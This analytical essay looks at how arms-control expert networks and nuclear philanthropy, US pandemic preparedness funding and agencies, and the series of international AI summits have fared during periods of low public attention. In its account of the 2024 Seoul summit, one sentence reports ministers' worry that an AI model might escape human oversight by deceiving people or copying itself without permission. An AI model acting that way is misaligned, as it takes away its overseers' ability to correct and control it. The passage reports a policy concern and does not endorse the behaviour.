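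Many of these people moved in and out of government. *Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council* (Daalder and Destler, 2001) lists the careers of former officials who took part in a discussion of arms control. One of them, Spurgeon Keeny, worked for the president's science adviser from 1958 and later became deputy director of the government's arms control agency under President Carter. Keeny left in 1981, when Ronald Reagan took office, spent four years at the National Academy of Sciences and then became president of the Arms Control Association. Organizations outside government thus kept an experienced official in the field under a president with other priorities. But the organizers of the discussion had invited people with long records in arms control, so the list can't show how many others left the field.

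Three of the network's main donors started funding nuclear work in the early 1980s, when fear of nuclear war was intense. Ploughshares, a foundation devoted to reducing nuclear danger, began in 1981. The Carnegie Corporation of New York dates its nuclear programme to 1983, and the MacArthur Foundation followed in 1984. All three were still making nuclear grants in 2020, decades after the scare had passed. Other donors, including the Hewlett Foundation, had already left the field.

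### From strategists' theories to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

*The Emergence of Cooperation* (Adler 1992) is an influential account of how arms-control experts can change policy. It describes American arms controllers as an epistemic community, a network of recognized experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy project. Members of such a community can come from different professions and need not agree on everything. The American arms controllers were divided into several factions, united mainly by their opposition to rival schools of thought. The study follows their ideas through four steps, from formation to a treaty.

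The ideas behind arms control formed in the late 1950s at universities, on government advisory committees and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at MIT, directed the staff of a 1957 study on defending the United States and concluded that no defence could really protect Americans in a nuclear war. The economist Thomas Schelling and others developed a theory of stability. They argued that war is least likely when neither side can gain by striking first, which requires both sides to have weapons that can survive an attack and hit back.

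In this theory, missile defences can be dangerous. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one of them can shoot down 100. Its defence is almost useless against a full attack. But if that country strikes first and destroys 900 of its opponent's missiles, it can stop the 100 that remain. Its leaders may be tempted to strike first in a crisis, and the opponent has a reason to build more missiles beforehand.

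The American government took up these ideas under President Kennedy, who appointed several people from the community. Wiesner became his science adviser, and Morton Halperin, who wrote a book on arms control with Schelling, advised the Defense Department. By 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was arguing against a large missile defence.

The ideas then had to spread to the Soviet Union, whose leaders at first saw nothing wrong with defending their own cities. McNamara made the American argument to Premier Alexei Kosygin at a summit in 1967 but did not persuade him. Scientists were making the same argument privately at Pugwash meetings and in a smaller Soviet-American study group. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, in Physics Today, reports that Jeremy Stone, who later directed the Federation of American Scientists, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue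 for a treaty.

The United States and the Soviet Union began formal negotiations in November 1969. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country only two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, far too few to stop a large attack.

The treaty came about fifteen years after Wiesner's study. Public fear of nuclear war in the United States had fallen sharply after the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, so the community did much of its work while public attention was low. Its ideas also survived the change from a Democratic to a Republican president in 1969. On Adler's account, then, the experts had a worked-out proposal available when governments wanted one, as the claim about standing bodies requires.

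### The seismic stations of 1986

The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, and the struggle to ban them shows in more detail who did the work and who paid for it. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) is an account by three physicists who took part. The American mass movement for a nuclear freeze had arguably peaked in June 1982, when about a million people gathered in New York. Some public interest remained in 1985, but the Reagan administration did not want a test ban, so the trough was clearer in official interest than in public attention.

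Verification was one of the main obstacles to a nuclear test ban. American opponents said that the Soviet Union could hide tests by exploding bombs in huge caverns, which would supposedly weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300. The physicists call this an exaggeration. The Soviet government was deeply suspicious of American demands for inspections on its territory.

Seismometers near the test sites could help with both problems, because small explosions are easier to distinguish from earthquakes at high frequencies, and high-frequency vibrations fade quickly as they travel through rock. In September 1979, instruments in Norway picked up a distant earthquake and a small Soviet test at almost the same time. The earthquake dominates the recording between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz (vibrations per second), but the test stands out as a spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. Its yield was half a kiloton,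 about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's.

In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet nuclear testing, and Reagan declined to join him. That October, Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who advised Gorbachev, proposed that scientists set up their own monitoring network and ask worried individuals and organizations to pay for it. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had a similar plan. In May 1986, after a workshop in Moscow, the council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to operate stations together near the main test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada.

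Peace Magazine's *Disarmament Campaigns* put the cost of the first eighteen months at $1.2 million, which the organizers were raising without government support. A seismologist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography recruited the American team, and an institute of the Soviet Academy provided the Soviet half. The Americans reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July, six weeks after the agreement. Although private donors paid, both governments had to cooperate. Velikhov got approval in Moscow over a weekend, and the council's chairman used contacts in the Reagan administration to speed up the American permits.

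The project had a quick effect in Congress. Christopher Paine, a congressional staffer who had attended the Moscow workshop, worked with Representative Edward Markey on a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The House passed it in August 1986, but supporters needed six more years to win over the Senate. In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that imposed a moratorium and required negotiations on a full ban. Those negotiations produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The treaty has still not entered into force, because nine of the countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so.

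The stations mattered to the House more as proof that the Soviet government would let American scientists work near a secret test site than for their data, since the seismologists had been in Kazakhstan for only a month. Von Hippel and his co-authors likewise conclude that demonstrations and visits to important sites attract much more attention than papers. The stations' influence on the 1992 law is harder to establish, because by then the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had less reason to develop new warheads.

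In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista places this episode in a longer history of contacts between Soviet and Western scientists, physicians and activists, and argues that these contacts helped bring about arms control from Khrushchev's time to Gorbachev's. Other observers consider the contacts' influence negligible and credit Reagan with ending the Cold War. Evangelista used Soviet archives, which are a useful check on the participants' memories. But the archives contained less than one might hope, according to notes of a 1994 conversation (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*).

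### Leaders' interests and unused ideas

Another explanation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty gives experts a smaller role. In August 1969 an amendment to stop the American missile defence programme failed in the Senate on a tied vote. President Nixon therefore had good reason to trade a system that Congress might cancel anyway for limits on Soviet missiles. Soviet leaders had reason to fear a race in a technology where the United States was ahead. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments often use arms-control negotiations to gain an advantage over their rivals, and that historians have few documents on Soviet motives.

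The two explanations are compatible. Interests explain fairly well why both governments wanted a deal in 1972, but not why they came to see limits on missile defences as a way to make war less likely. That idea was far from obvious, and the experts had spent a decade explaining it. Adler and Haas (1992) concede in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa de investigación reflectivo* that cooperation may depend on how far governments use their power to support practices that experts helped to create.

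The treaty's later history supports this concession. When Reagan proposed a space-based missile defence in 1983, Soviet scientists wrote to ask whether their American colleagues still opposed such systems. About fifteen years after his trips to Moscow, Stone drafted the Federation of American Scientists' reply, which called for a stronger treaty. The organization and its argument had both survived. But in the 1990s North Korea's missile programme increased American demand for a limited defence. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that President Clinton tried and failed to amend the treaty. George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002. The community still existed and many of its members objected, but they could not save the treaty.

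These histories may also exaggerate the value of expert networks, because historians are more likely to study ideas that governments adopted. Adler notes that other communities of the same period wanted total disarmament or world government. Some had organizations and devoted members, but no superpower adopted their plans. A fairer test would take every proposal that experts had ready at a given date and count those that governments later adopted. The account by von Hippel and his co-authors allows a rough version of this test for a few ideas of the 1980s and early 1990s.

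| Idea | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Seismic stations near test sites | Scientists built them in 1986, and the demonstration helped a test moratorium pass the House |
| Verified dismantling of nuclear warheads | A joint study group proposed a method in 1990, but the US Energy Department questioned its value and no treaty has required it |
| Estimating past plutonium production from traces in reactor graphite | A US government laboratory confirmed that the method works, but no arms control agreement uses it |
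| Diluting uranium from Soviet warheads to make reactor fuel | The United States bought fuel made from 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium between 1993 and 2013 |

The list is too short to give a success rate, and the participants had reason to remember their successes. Still, two ideas that passed technical review have gone unused for more than thirty years. The uranium deal, perhaps the most valuable result, was a new idea rather than one from an old stock of proposals. Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, suggested it to a senior Soviet nuclear official at a workshop in October 1991, when the Soviet economy was collapsing. The deal eventually used material from about 20,000 warheads and earned Russia roughly $17 billion. The network contributed mainly by bringing Neff together with an official who could act on his idea.

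Expert support was often not enough in the 1990s either. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of American and Russian scientists who promoted nuclear cooperation in that decade, reports that many of the resulting programmes eventually faltered.

### MacArthur's withdrawal

Experts outside government depend on donors, who can lose interest just as presidents can. The Arms Control Association takes no money from the US government and relies almost entirely on foundations and individuals, according to its director's letter *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025). The MacArthur Foundation, one of the field's two largest donors, decided at the end of 2020 to stop making nuclear grants.

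MacArthur's share of the field's money is uncertain. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) puts its nuclear grants at about $15 million a year from 2014 to 2020, out of roughly $47 million from all private donors, or just under a third. MacArthur's own estimate was around 45%. The share depends heavily on which years are counted, because total funding varied so much. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question written for forecasters, gives totals of $83.7 million for 2018 and $33.5 million for 2020. Grants of $15 million would be 18% of the first total and 45% of the second. The total for 2021 was $27.2 million, so funding seems to have fallen steeply before MacArthur's last payments, although the figures for recent years may have been incomplete.

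MacArthur gave its grantees about three years to adjust. It committed a final $30 million and, in *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, scheduled the last payments for the end of 2023. The programme closed in 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine brought what Toma describes as the first credible nuclear threats by a superpower in decades.

MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, which gives the foundation's reasons, reports that grantees had built up a "reservoir of credible policy solutions" and helped keep channels of communication between governments open. But reviewers saw no clear path to the programme's two goals, a stronger international nuclear regime by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. The foundation thus accepted that its grantees had helped prepare for agreements, but it was paying for agreements by a fixed date.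 Deadlines are one way for a donor to tell useful preparation from wasted effort, but they will also tend to end a programme when public attention is low and governments are least likely to sign anything.

The evidence on lost staff is mostly qualitative. Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" with very high confidence, but no before-and-after count of nuclear specialists has confirmed it. Ploughshares Fund's *Evolving the Field* (2022) surveyed 158 people in December 2021, and two-thirds named dwindling funding as the field's most critical challenge. The sample was not representative. MacArthur was also still paying its grantees at the time, so the answers partly reflect what people feared would happen.

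*Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), an evaluation published by MacArthur, comes closer to measuring the effects. It draws on 62 interviews held between December 2022 and July 2024. Ten core organizations had received $12.8 million of the final grants as flexible support. Nearly half of them found at least some replacement money, but most still doubted that they could go on working as before. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of scarce funding and poor working conditions. The evaluation also found that the same people had led the field for decades. A network can therefore preserve its older experts' knowledge through a funding shortage while losing the people who would replace them.

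The Natural Resources Defense Council, which had organized the seismic stations, closed its nuclear programme in 2023 and laid off its leading nuclear lawyer. By then the programme worked mostly on safety and radioactive waste. *Environmental Groups Cut Programs as Funding Shifts to Climate Change*, a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, attributes the closure to donors' shift towards climate change.

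New donors have replaced part of the money. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on large global risks, expected to give about $10 million a year, and Toma calculated that this would leave a gap of about $5 million after 2023. In April 2025 Carnegie, Longview and two other donors started a joint fund with $10.2 million to spend over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is about $5.1 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to spend, and some of it comes from Carnegie, which was already funding the field. The fund's first call drew nearly 500 applications, and 12 projects received a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026).

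The new funding is often tied to a particular subject. In October 2025 Carnegie awarded $3.2 million for research on how technologies such as AI and spacecraft affect nuclear risk (*$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). The Arms Control Association and its partners received $500,000 of this to write safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations. The field has adapted in this way before. Gross writes in *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises* that arms control scholars kept their funding after the Cold War by presenting their expertise as a way to stop new countries and terrorists from acquiring nuclear weapons.

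The loss of MacArthur's money does not explain why New START expired without a successor. Toma wrote in June 2022, while grantees were still spending the final grants, that the war in Ukraine had left no prospect of a new treaty. Specialists have also kept producing proposals. In *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, Kroenig and Marine (2026) argue for an agreement that includes China, whose arsenal they expect to reach 1,500 warheads by 2035.

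## Budgets and audits of pandemic preparedness agencies

Private donors pay for much of the nuclear field, but pandemic preparedness depends mainly on public budgets, which are easier to follow from year to year. People who work on epidemics call the cycle of attention "panic and neglect". Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, used the phrase in April 2017, when the bank's new fund for outbreaks still had only two donors, according to Devex's *Pandemic response a cycle of 'panic and neglect,' says World Bank president*. In May 2017, the World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* reported that 37 countries had completed an outside review of their preparedness, but only two had turned the results into plans with costs attached. The head of the World Health Organization repeated the phrase in February 2020. Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues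 write in *Responding to Pandemic Risk* that the cycle persists even after COVID-19.

The phrase implies that budgets jump after each outbreak and then shrink until the next one.

### State and local grants since 2002

Letters containing anthrax spores killed five Americans in autumn 2001, and Congress responded by funding state and local health departments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has distributed a preparedness grant every year since. The grant goes to every state, four large localities, and eight territories and associated states, and pays for epidemiologists, laboratory staff and emergency planners.

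| Fiscal year | Events | Appropriation, $ million | In 2024 dollars, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Anthrax attacks | 940 | 1,640 |
| 2003 | Smallpox vaccination campaign | 1,039 | 1,770 |
| 2009 | H1N1 influenza pandemic begins | 747 | 1,090 |
| 2016 | Ebola epidemic in West Africa ends | 651 | 850 |
| 2020 | COVID-19 pandemic begins | 675 | 820 |
| 2024 | | 735 | 735 |
| 2026 | | 735 | about 690 |

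The appropriations up to 2009 come from CDC's *Public Health Preparedness*, and the 2016 figure comes from Homeland Security Today's *States’ Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts*. Later figures come from Trust for America's Health, a nonprofit that campaigns for larger grants. The last column adjusts the figures for inflation using the consumer price index and assumes 3% inflation a year after 2024.

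The table shows one panic, followed by a long decline. By 2020 the grant had lost half its purchasing power, matching the calculation in Trust for America's Health's *New Report Shows Uneven COVID-19 Response Was Years in the Making* (2020). No later emergency reversed the decline, because Congress paid for each one separately. CDC kept the money for the 2009 pandemic apart from its regular preparedness grants. In December 2014 Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency funds for Ebola. When Congress was slow to act on the Zika virus in 2016, the health secretary took $44 million out of the preparedness grants (Trust for America's Health, 2022). CDC's grants to the states rose from $7.7 billion in 2019 to nearly $20 billion in 2020. The regular preparedness grant supplied only $611 million of the 2020 total, or 3%, according to CDC.

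"Panic and neglect" is therefore a fair description of total spending, but the regular budget jumped once and then eroded slowly. Congress raised the grant by $60 million between 2020 and 2024, but prices rose faster, so the grant was about 10% smaller in real terms after the worst pandemic in a century.

Emergency money can't easily replace the regular grant, because health departments struggle to hire and keep experts on funds that will soon run out. In 2025 the federal government ended a set of grants that had begun as COVID-19 funding, and Alabama's health department lost about $190 million overnight. Its head, Scott Harris, told Trust for America's Health (2025) that about 140 staff came to work with no funding for their salaries. Some of them had been training nursing homes and hospitals in infection control. *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19*, an article on a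 parallel programme for hospitals, describes the general pattern as a short rise in resilience followed by a steady loss of those gains.

The size of the decline is uncertain because the figures before 2016 include several smaller programmes as well as the main grant. Awards to health departments are easier to compare over time. CDC awarded them about $918 million in the 2002 cycle, according to the archived web page *State Programs*, and $654 million in fiscal year 2024. This is a fall of 59% after inflation, so the change in definition did not create the decline.

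Not all of the decline in funding was neglect, because much of the early money went on equipment that a laboratory buys only once. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes a brief surge in which many American laboratories upgraded their instruments and computer networks and hired staff. Some health departments also received money faster than they could use it. In August 2004, one state had not yet committed 24% of the $45.6 million it had received. A smaller budget could have been enough to maintain what was built in the first years, but nobody seems to have calculated how large it needed to be.

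According to Trust for America's Health (2023), the grant left emergency operations centres, warehouses and refrigerated supply chains for mass vaccination that could be used in 2020. The organization also blames years of cuts for what it calls the country's "flat-footed response", and notes that some health departments were still using fax machines. The cuts very likely did some harm, but a national budget series can't separate their effect from everything else that went wrong that year.

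### Vaccines, masks and a White House office

In 2020 the pandemic tested whether three federal bodies had both the organization (a name, staff and a budget) and the capability to do a particular thing in time, such as delivering a million masks within a week.

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs that have few buyers in normal times. Congress created it in December 2006, after a scare over bird flu. Between emergencies, BARDA supported vaccine platforms, methods that a company can adapt to a new disease by changing one component. In 2016 it offered Moderna up to $125 million for a Zika vaccine based on messenger RNA. It also worked with Johnson & Johnson on an Ebola vaccine that used a modified cold virus. Both companies used the same methods against COVID-19, and by the end of April 2020 BARDA had agreed to give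 both new funding.

This is probably the strongest evidence for a standing body in the pandemic record, although BARDA had a lot of help. Other agencies had paid for much of the underlying science, and Congress supplied billions of dollars in emergency money. Pfizer and BioNTech developed the first vaccine authorized in the United States without BARDA's development funding, though they had a large government order.

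BARDA's attempts to keep manufacturing in reserve went badly. In 2012 the health department hired Emergent BioSolutions to keep a factory in Baltimore ready for a pandemic. When the factory had to make vaccines on a large scale, workers contaminated enough Johnson & Johnson vaccine for up to 15 million doses. BARDA had also ordered the design of a cheap portable ventilator in 2010. A larger company bought the manufacturer and left the project in 2014, and the government had not received any ventilators of the replacement model when COVID-19 arrived.

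The Strategic National Stockpile holds medicines and equipment for emergencies. During the 2009 pandemic, officials sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter small particles. The government never replaced most of them. In early 2020 the stockpile held roughly 12 million, and the health department estimated that the country might need 3.5 billion in a severe pandemic.

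Lack of money only partly explains why the stockpile fell short in 2020. It received $570 million in 2009 and $705 million in 2020, about the same after inflation, although it got less in some of the years between. Managers prioritized drugs and vaccines against anthrax and smallpox, which nobody else would store, and expected hospitals to buy masks on the open market. That was reasonable preparation for an attack on one American city. But in 2020 every country wanted masks at the same time, and China made many of them. Although it still had its budget and warehouses, the stockpile could no longer do what it had done in 2009.

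The third body was a White House directorate for global health security and biodefence, which President Obama's staff set up after the Ebola outbreak of 2014. President Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, dissolved it in May 2018. Its head left, and some of the staff moved to a new directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction. *The Covid-19 pandemic in the United States*, a medical commentary, lists the dissolution among the steps that dismantled the public health response.

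Beth Cameron, the directorate's first head, wrote in the *Washington Post* in March 2020 that closing it had removed the people whose job was to notice an outbreak early and push the rest of the government to act. Tim Morrison, who had run its successor, replied in the same newspaper that the new directorate combined overlapping offices in an oversized National Security Council staff, and that the biodefence experts had carried on with their work.

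Morrison has a point about early warning. Officials at the National Security Council were worried about the virus in January 2020, and at the end of that month Trump restricted travel from China. Cameron's case is stronger for February. CDC had sent the states faulty test kits, and regulators were slow to let other laboratories use their own tests, so for several weeks officials could hardly track the spread of the virus. A senior official responsible only for pandemics might have noticed sooner that the two agencies were delaying each other. But that official would still have worked for a president who was playing down the danger in public, and the White House did not follow the 69-page guide to the early response that the old directorate had left. The dissolution may have slowed the government's response somewhat, but it probably mattered less than the failures in testing and supply.

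### The Crimson Contagion exercise

The US health department had rehearsed a very similar emergency the year before. Its Crimson Contagion exercise ran from January to August 2019 and involved 12 states and 19 federal departments and agencies. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, and 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died.

The draft report from October 2019 described many of the problems the country was about to have. Federal agencies disagreed about who was in charge. States did not know how to ask for supplies, and their requests went to several places at once. The government had no clear source of money for the response, and American factories could not make enough masks and other protective equipment.

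The organizations that ran the exercise worked as intended, and the government knew of real faults about three months before the first cases in Wuhan. In that time, officials could have decided who would lead or told the states where to send their requests, although nobody could have rebuilt mask production. Similar faults had appeared in earlier exercises and outbreaks, which suggests that the health department recorded lessons more reliably than it assigned people to act on them.

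### Preparedness scores and deaths

The Global Health Security Index, which two American research groups and the Economist Intelligence Unit published in October 2019, tried to measure capability directly. It scored 195 countries on matters such as laboratories, surveillance and emergency plans. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, but both then had high COVID-19 death rates for rich countries.

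Two large studies reached different conclusions about whether such scores had any value. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died (*The Lancet*, 2022). Countries where people trusted their government and one another tended to have fewer infections. Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with higher scores on the index had lower excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years (*BMJ Global Health*, 2023).

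Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count deaths. A country with good laboratories detects more of its COVID-19 deaths, so official death counts make well-prepared countries look worse than they were. High-scoring countries also tend to have many old people, who were far more likely to die. Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for both problems. The Lancet group also adjusted for age and used estimates of true infections, but it studied different outcomes, analyzing infections and the risk of death after infection separately. High-scoring countries also tend to be rich, and rich countries have better hospitals and got vaccines earlier, so a link between scores and survival may partly reflect wealth.

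Preparedness scores recorded whether a country had a plan, a laboratory network or an emergency law better than they predicted whether leaders would use them. The United States had excellent laboratories in January 2020, but for several weeks most of them were not allowed to test for the virus.

### The record since COVID-19

In December 2022 Congress tried to make the White House office permanent by creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by statute, with a director and up to 25 employees. The office opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration left it without a director, and by mid-2025 it had almost no staff. The statute prevents a president from abolishing the office alone, but not from leaving it empty. Thirty years earlier, Congress had similarly left the Office of Technology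 Assessment without staff while its statute remained in force.

The state grants, by contrast, kept their funding after their authorization lapsed. A 2019 law reauthorized them only through fiscal year 2023 (Trust for America's Health, 2020). A December 2024 spending deal included a renewal, but Congress dropped it along with much of the rest of the deal. Congress continued to provide $735 million a year, including in fiscal year 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026). The administration had asked for $350 million and had also proposed abolishing the agency that contains BARDA and the stockpile.

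BARDA has survived, but in August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 of its messenger RNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. Many vaccine scientists disagreed and pointed out that no other method had produced a vaccine for a new virus so quickly. If they are right, the government is giving up the platform that made BARDA most useful in 2020. A federal report of July 2026 estimated that vaccines, drugs and related preparations would need another $66.9 billion through fiscal year 2031, according to the College of American Pathologists' *Federal report highlights public health funding gap* (2026).

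The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert panel that WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018, warned in September 2019 of a "very real threat" of a fast-moving airborne pandemic that could destroy almost 5% of the world economy, as Jha recalled at the start of COVID-19. The warning came only months before the pandemic but had little visible effect. The board has continued to publish reports, but it can't compel any government to act on them.

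WHO's members went further in May 2025, when they adopted a Pandemic Agreement after more than three years of negotiation. They left the hardest part for an annex, which must settle how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and what they get in return, such as vaccines. Members asked for the annex by May 2026, and countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is adopted. The United States took no part in the final vote, and its withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026. The negotiations kept pandemic preparedness on the diplomatic calendar while public interest was falling, but the agreement doesn't yet oblige countries to share samples or vaccines.

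In the United States, the gap between budgets and capabilities has become unusually wide. Congressional Research Service (2026) puts CDC's core funding for fiscal year 2026 at $9.2 billion, almost unchanged from the year before, although the administration has requested only $5.5 billion for 2027 and wants to move some programmes elsewhere. But between late 2024 and May 2026, the agency lost about 3,600 employees, or 28% of its workforce, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). The appropriations don't show this loss. Katherine Wells, who runs the health department in Lubbock, Texas, said in 2025 that she wouldn't know what was missing at CDC until she needed it.

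The federal government is not well placed to judge how prepared the states are. In 2003 the White House budget office gave the federal preparedness grants to states a score of 26% for results and rated them "Results Not Demonstrated", according to *Detailed Information on the CDC*. The health department later defined 15 public health capabilities, such as large-scale laboratory testing, and required states to assess themselves against them every year, but it dropped that requirement in 2024 to reduce paperwork. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) found that federal officials now check whether states complete 34 required activities, including plans, training and exercises, but collect no information on whether states could do what the capabilities describe. CDC officials told GAO that capabilities are hard to compare because states face different threats. The health department nevertheless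 accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting the information again.

An appropriation can fund an organization for decades, but the organization stays capable only if someone also replaces masks that are used up and experts who leave, and regularly tests whether the whole arrangement still works. Under the present rules, a state could complete all 34 activities on time and still be unable to run enough diagnostic tests in the first month of a pandemic.

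## The record of AI summits and international AI assessment reports

Governments have held a series of AI summits since November 2023, and two groups of scientists publish regular assessments of AI risk. The summits and assessments have a much weaker legal basis than the UN climate conferences, and the summits have already moved far from their original subject.

### Four summits and a fifth in preparation

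The first summit, at Bletchley Park in England, was about the most advanced AI models. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the United Kingdom, the United States, China and 25 other countries warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that might not follow human intentions.

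Six months later, in Seoul, ministers were more specific and described two kinds of severe risk. A model might help a terrorist group make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model would pose a severe risk without added safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

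| Summit | Who signed | Severe risks in the text | Continuing work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control | A promise to meet again in 2024 and to support a research network |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; China signed neither text | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades oversight | Proposals for thresholds; a network of AI safety institutes |
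| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or UK | None | Observatories for AI's effects on energy and jobs; support for a UN panel and dialogue |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, China and UK | None | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools and advice |
| Geneva, planned for April to June 2027 | Not yet held | Agenda still open in May 2026 | Swiss officials are considering how to make the series permanent |

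The thresholds were a clear test of whether one summit would continue another's work. The Paris statement, published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), contains no thresholds and doesn't mention the plan. Its signatories praised the first two summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but the only risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity".

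Companies made more progress on their part of the Seoul agenda. Sixteen AI companies had promised in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Part of the work therefore continued, but inside the companies that governments had hoped to hold to common thresholds.

The summit texts largely stopped mentioning risk after Seoul. The word "risk", including plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", appears 18 times in the Bletchley declaration, 22 times in the Seoul ministers' statement and once in the Paris statement. The New Delhi declaration contains neither "risk" nor "safety". A government can mention risk without acting on it, and the texts differ in length. But the drop is too large for length to explain, and the passages on severe harm also disappeared.

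The New Delhi text has a section on "secure and trusted AI", in which governments recognize the importance of security and of voluntary, industry-led measures. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers. Fortune (2026) counted 88 just after the summit, so a few governments probably joined later.

No treaty requires another AI summit. The series continues only if a government volunteers to host the next one and pays for it, and each host can choose a new theme. So far, governments have volunteered. Switzerland has secured the money for Geneva, and the United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). But the gaps between summits are getting longer. Seoul came less than seven months after Bletchley, Paris about nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will come at least 13 months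 after New Delhi.

Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes an online workshop in May 2026 at which Swiss officials discussed the summit series' lack of continuity. They wanted to institutionalize the summits without duplicating the UN's work, but had not settled the date, format or scope of their own summit. Participants suggested a public register that would give every summit promise a named owner and a deadline, with reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. If such a register had existed in 2024, someone would at least have had to explain at the Paris summit what had happened to the thresholds.

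### Lost subject or wider participation

Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a Brookings commentary, see a clear shift at the summits from governance and safety towards innovation and the promotion of national AI companies. They also argue that even the early summits never gave a central place to solidarity or AI's effects on society, and that the New Delhi summit left civil society groups out of the main discussions while technology executives took part. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) also reported that the Paris summit sidelined the discussion of risks.

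Others think the wider agenda was worth having. In DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), Konstantinos Komaitis calls the New Delhi declaration a necessary diplomatic step and welcomes its attention to health, farming and education as a corrective to talk of existential risk and corporate competition. Countries from Africa, Asia and Latin America had more influence on the tone than before. But Komaitis also criticizes the declaration's lack of safety commitments. Casovan (2026), who took part in the summit, writes in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that there was so much emphasis on cooperation that it seemed almost like a return to the discussions at Bletchley.

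The argument for a broad agenda is that governments will keep attending a summit that offers them something they want. Most countries don't build advanced models, so a summit about testing them gives their ministers little to do. The number of signatories, counting international organizations, did rise from 29 to 92, and the United States and United Kingdom returned after refusing to sign in Paris.

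But their return is weak evidence for the argument. The United States signed the texts on severe risk in 2023 and 2024, under President Biden, and refused a much milder one in 2025, under President Trump. The British government said it had refused partly because the Paris text didn't deal adequately with national security, but a year later it endorsed a declaration that contains even less on the subject. Domestic politics and relations with the host probably explain these decisions better than the breadth of the agenda does.

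Wider participation may still prove useful. If a serious accident happened shortly before the Geneva summit, almost a hundred governments would have a meeting at which to discuss it. But they would have very little agreed language to start from, because the text they all endorsed in New Delhi doesn't mention risk.

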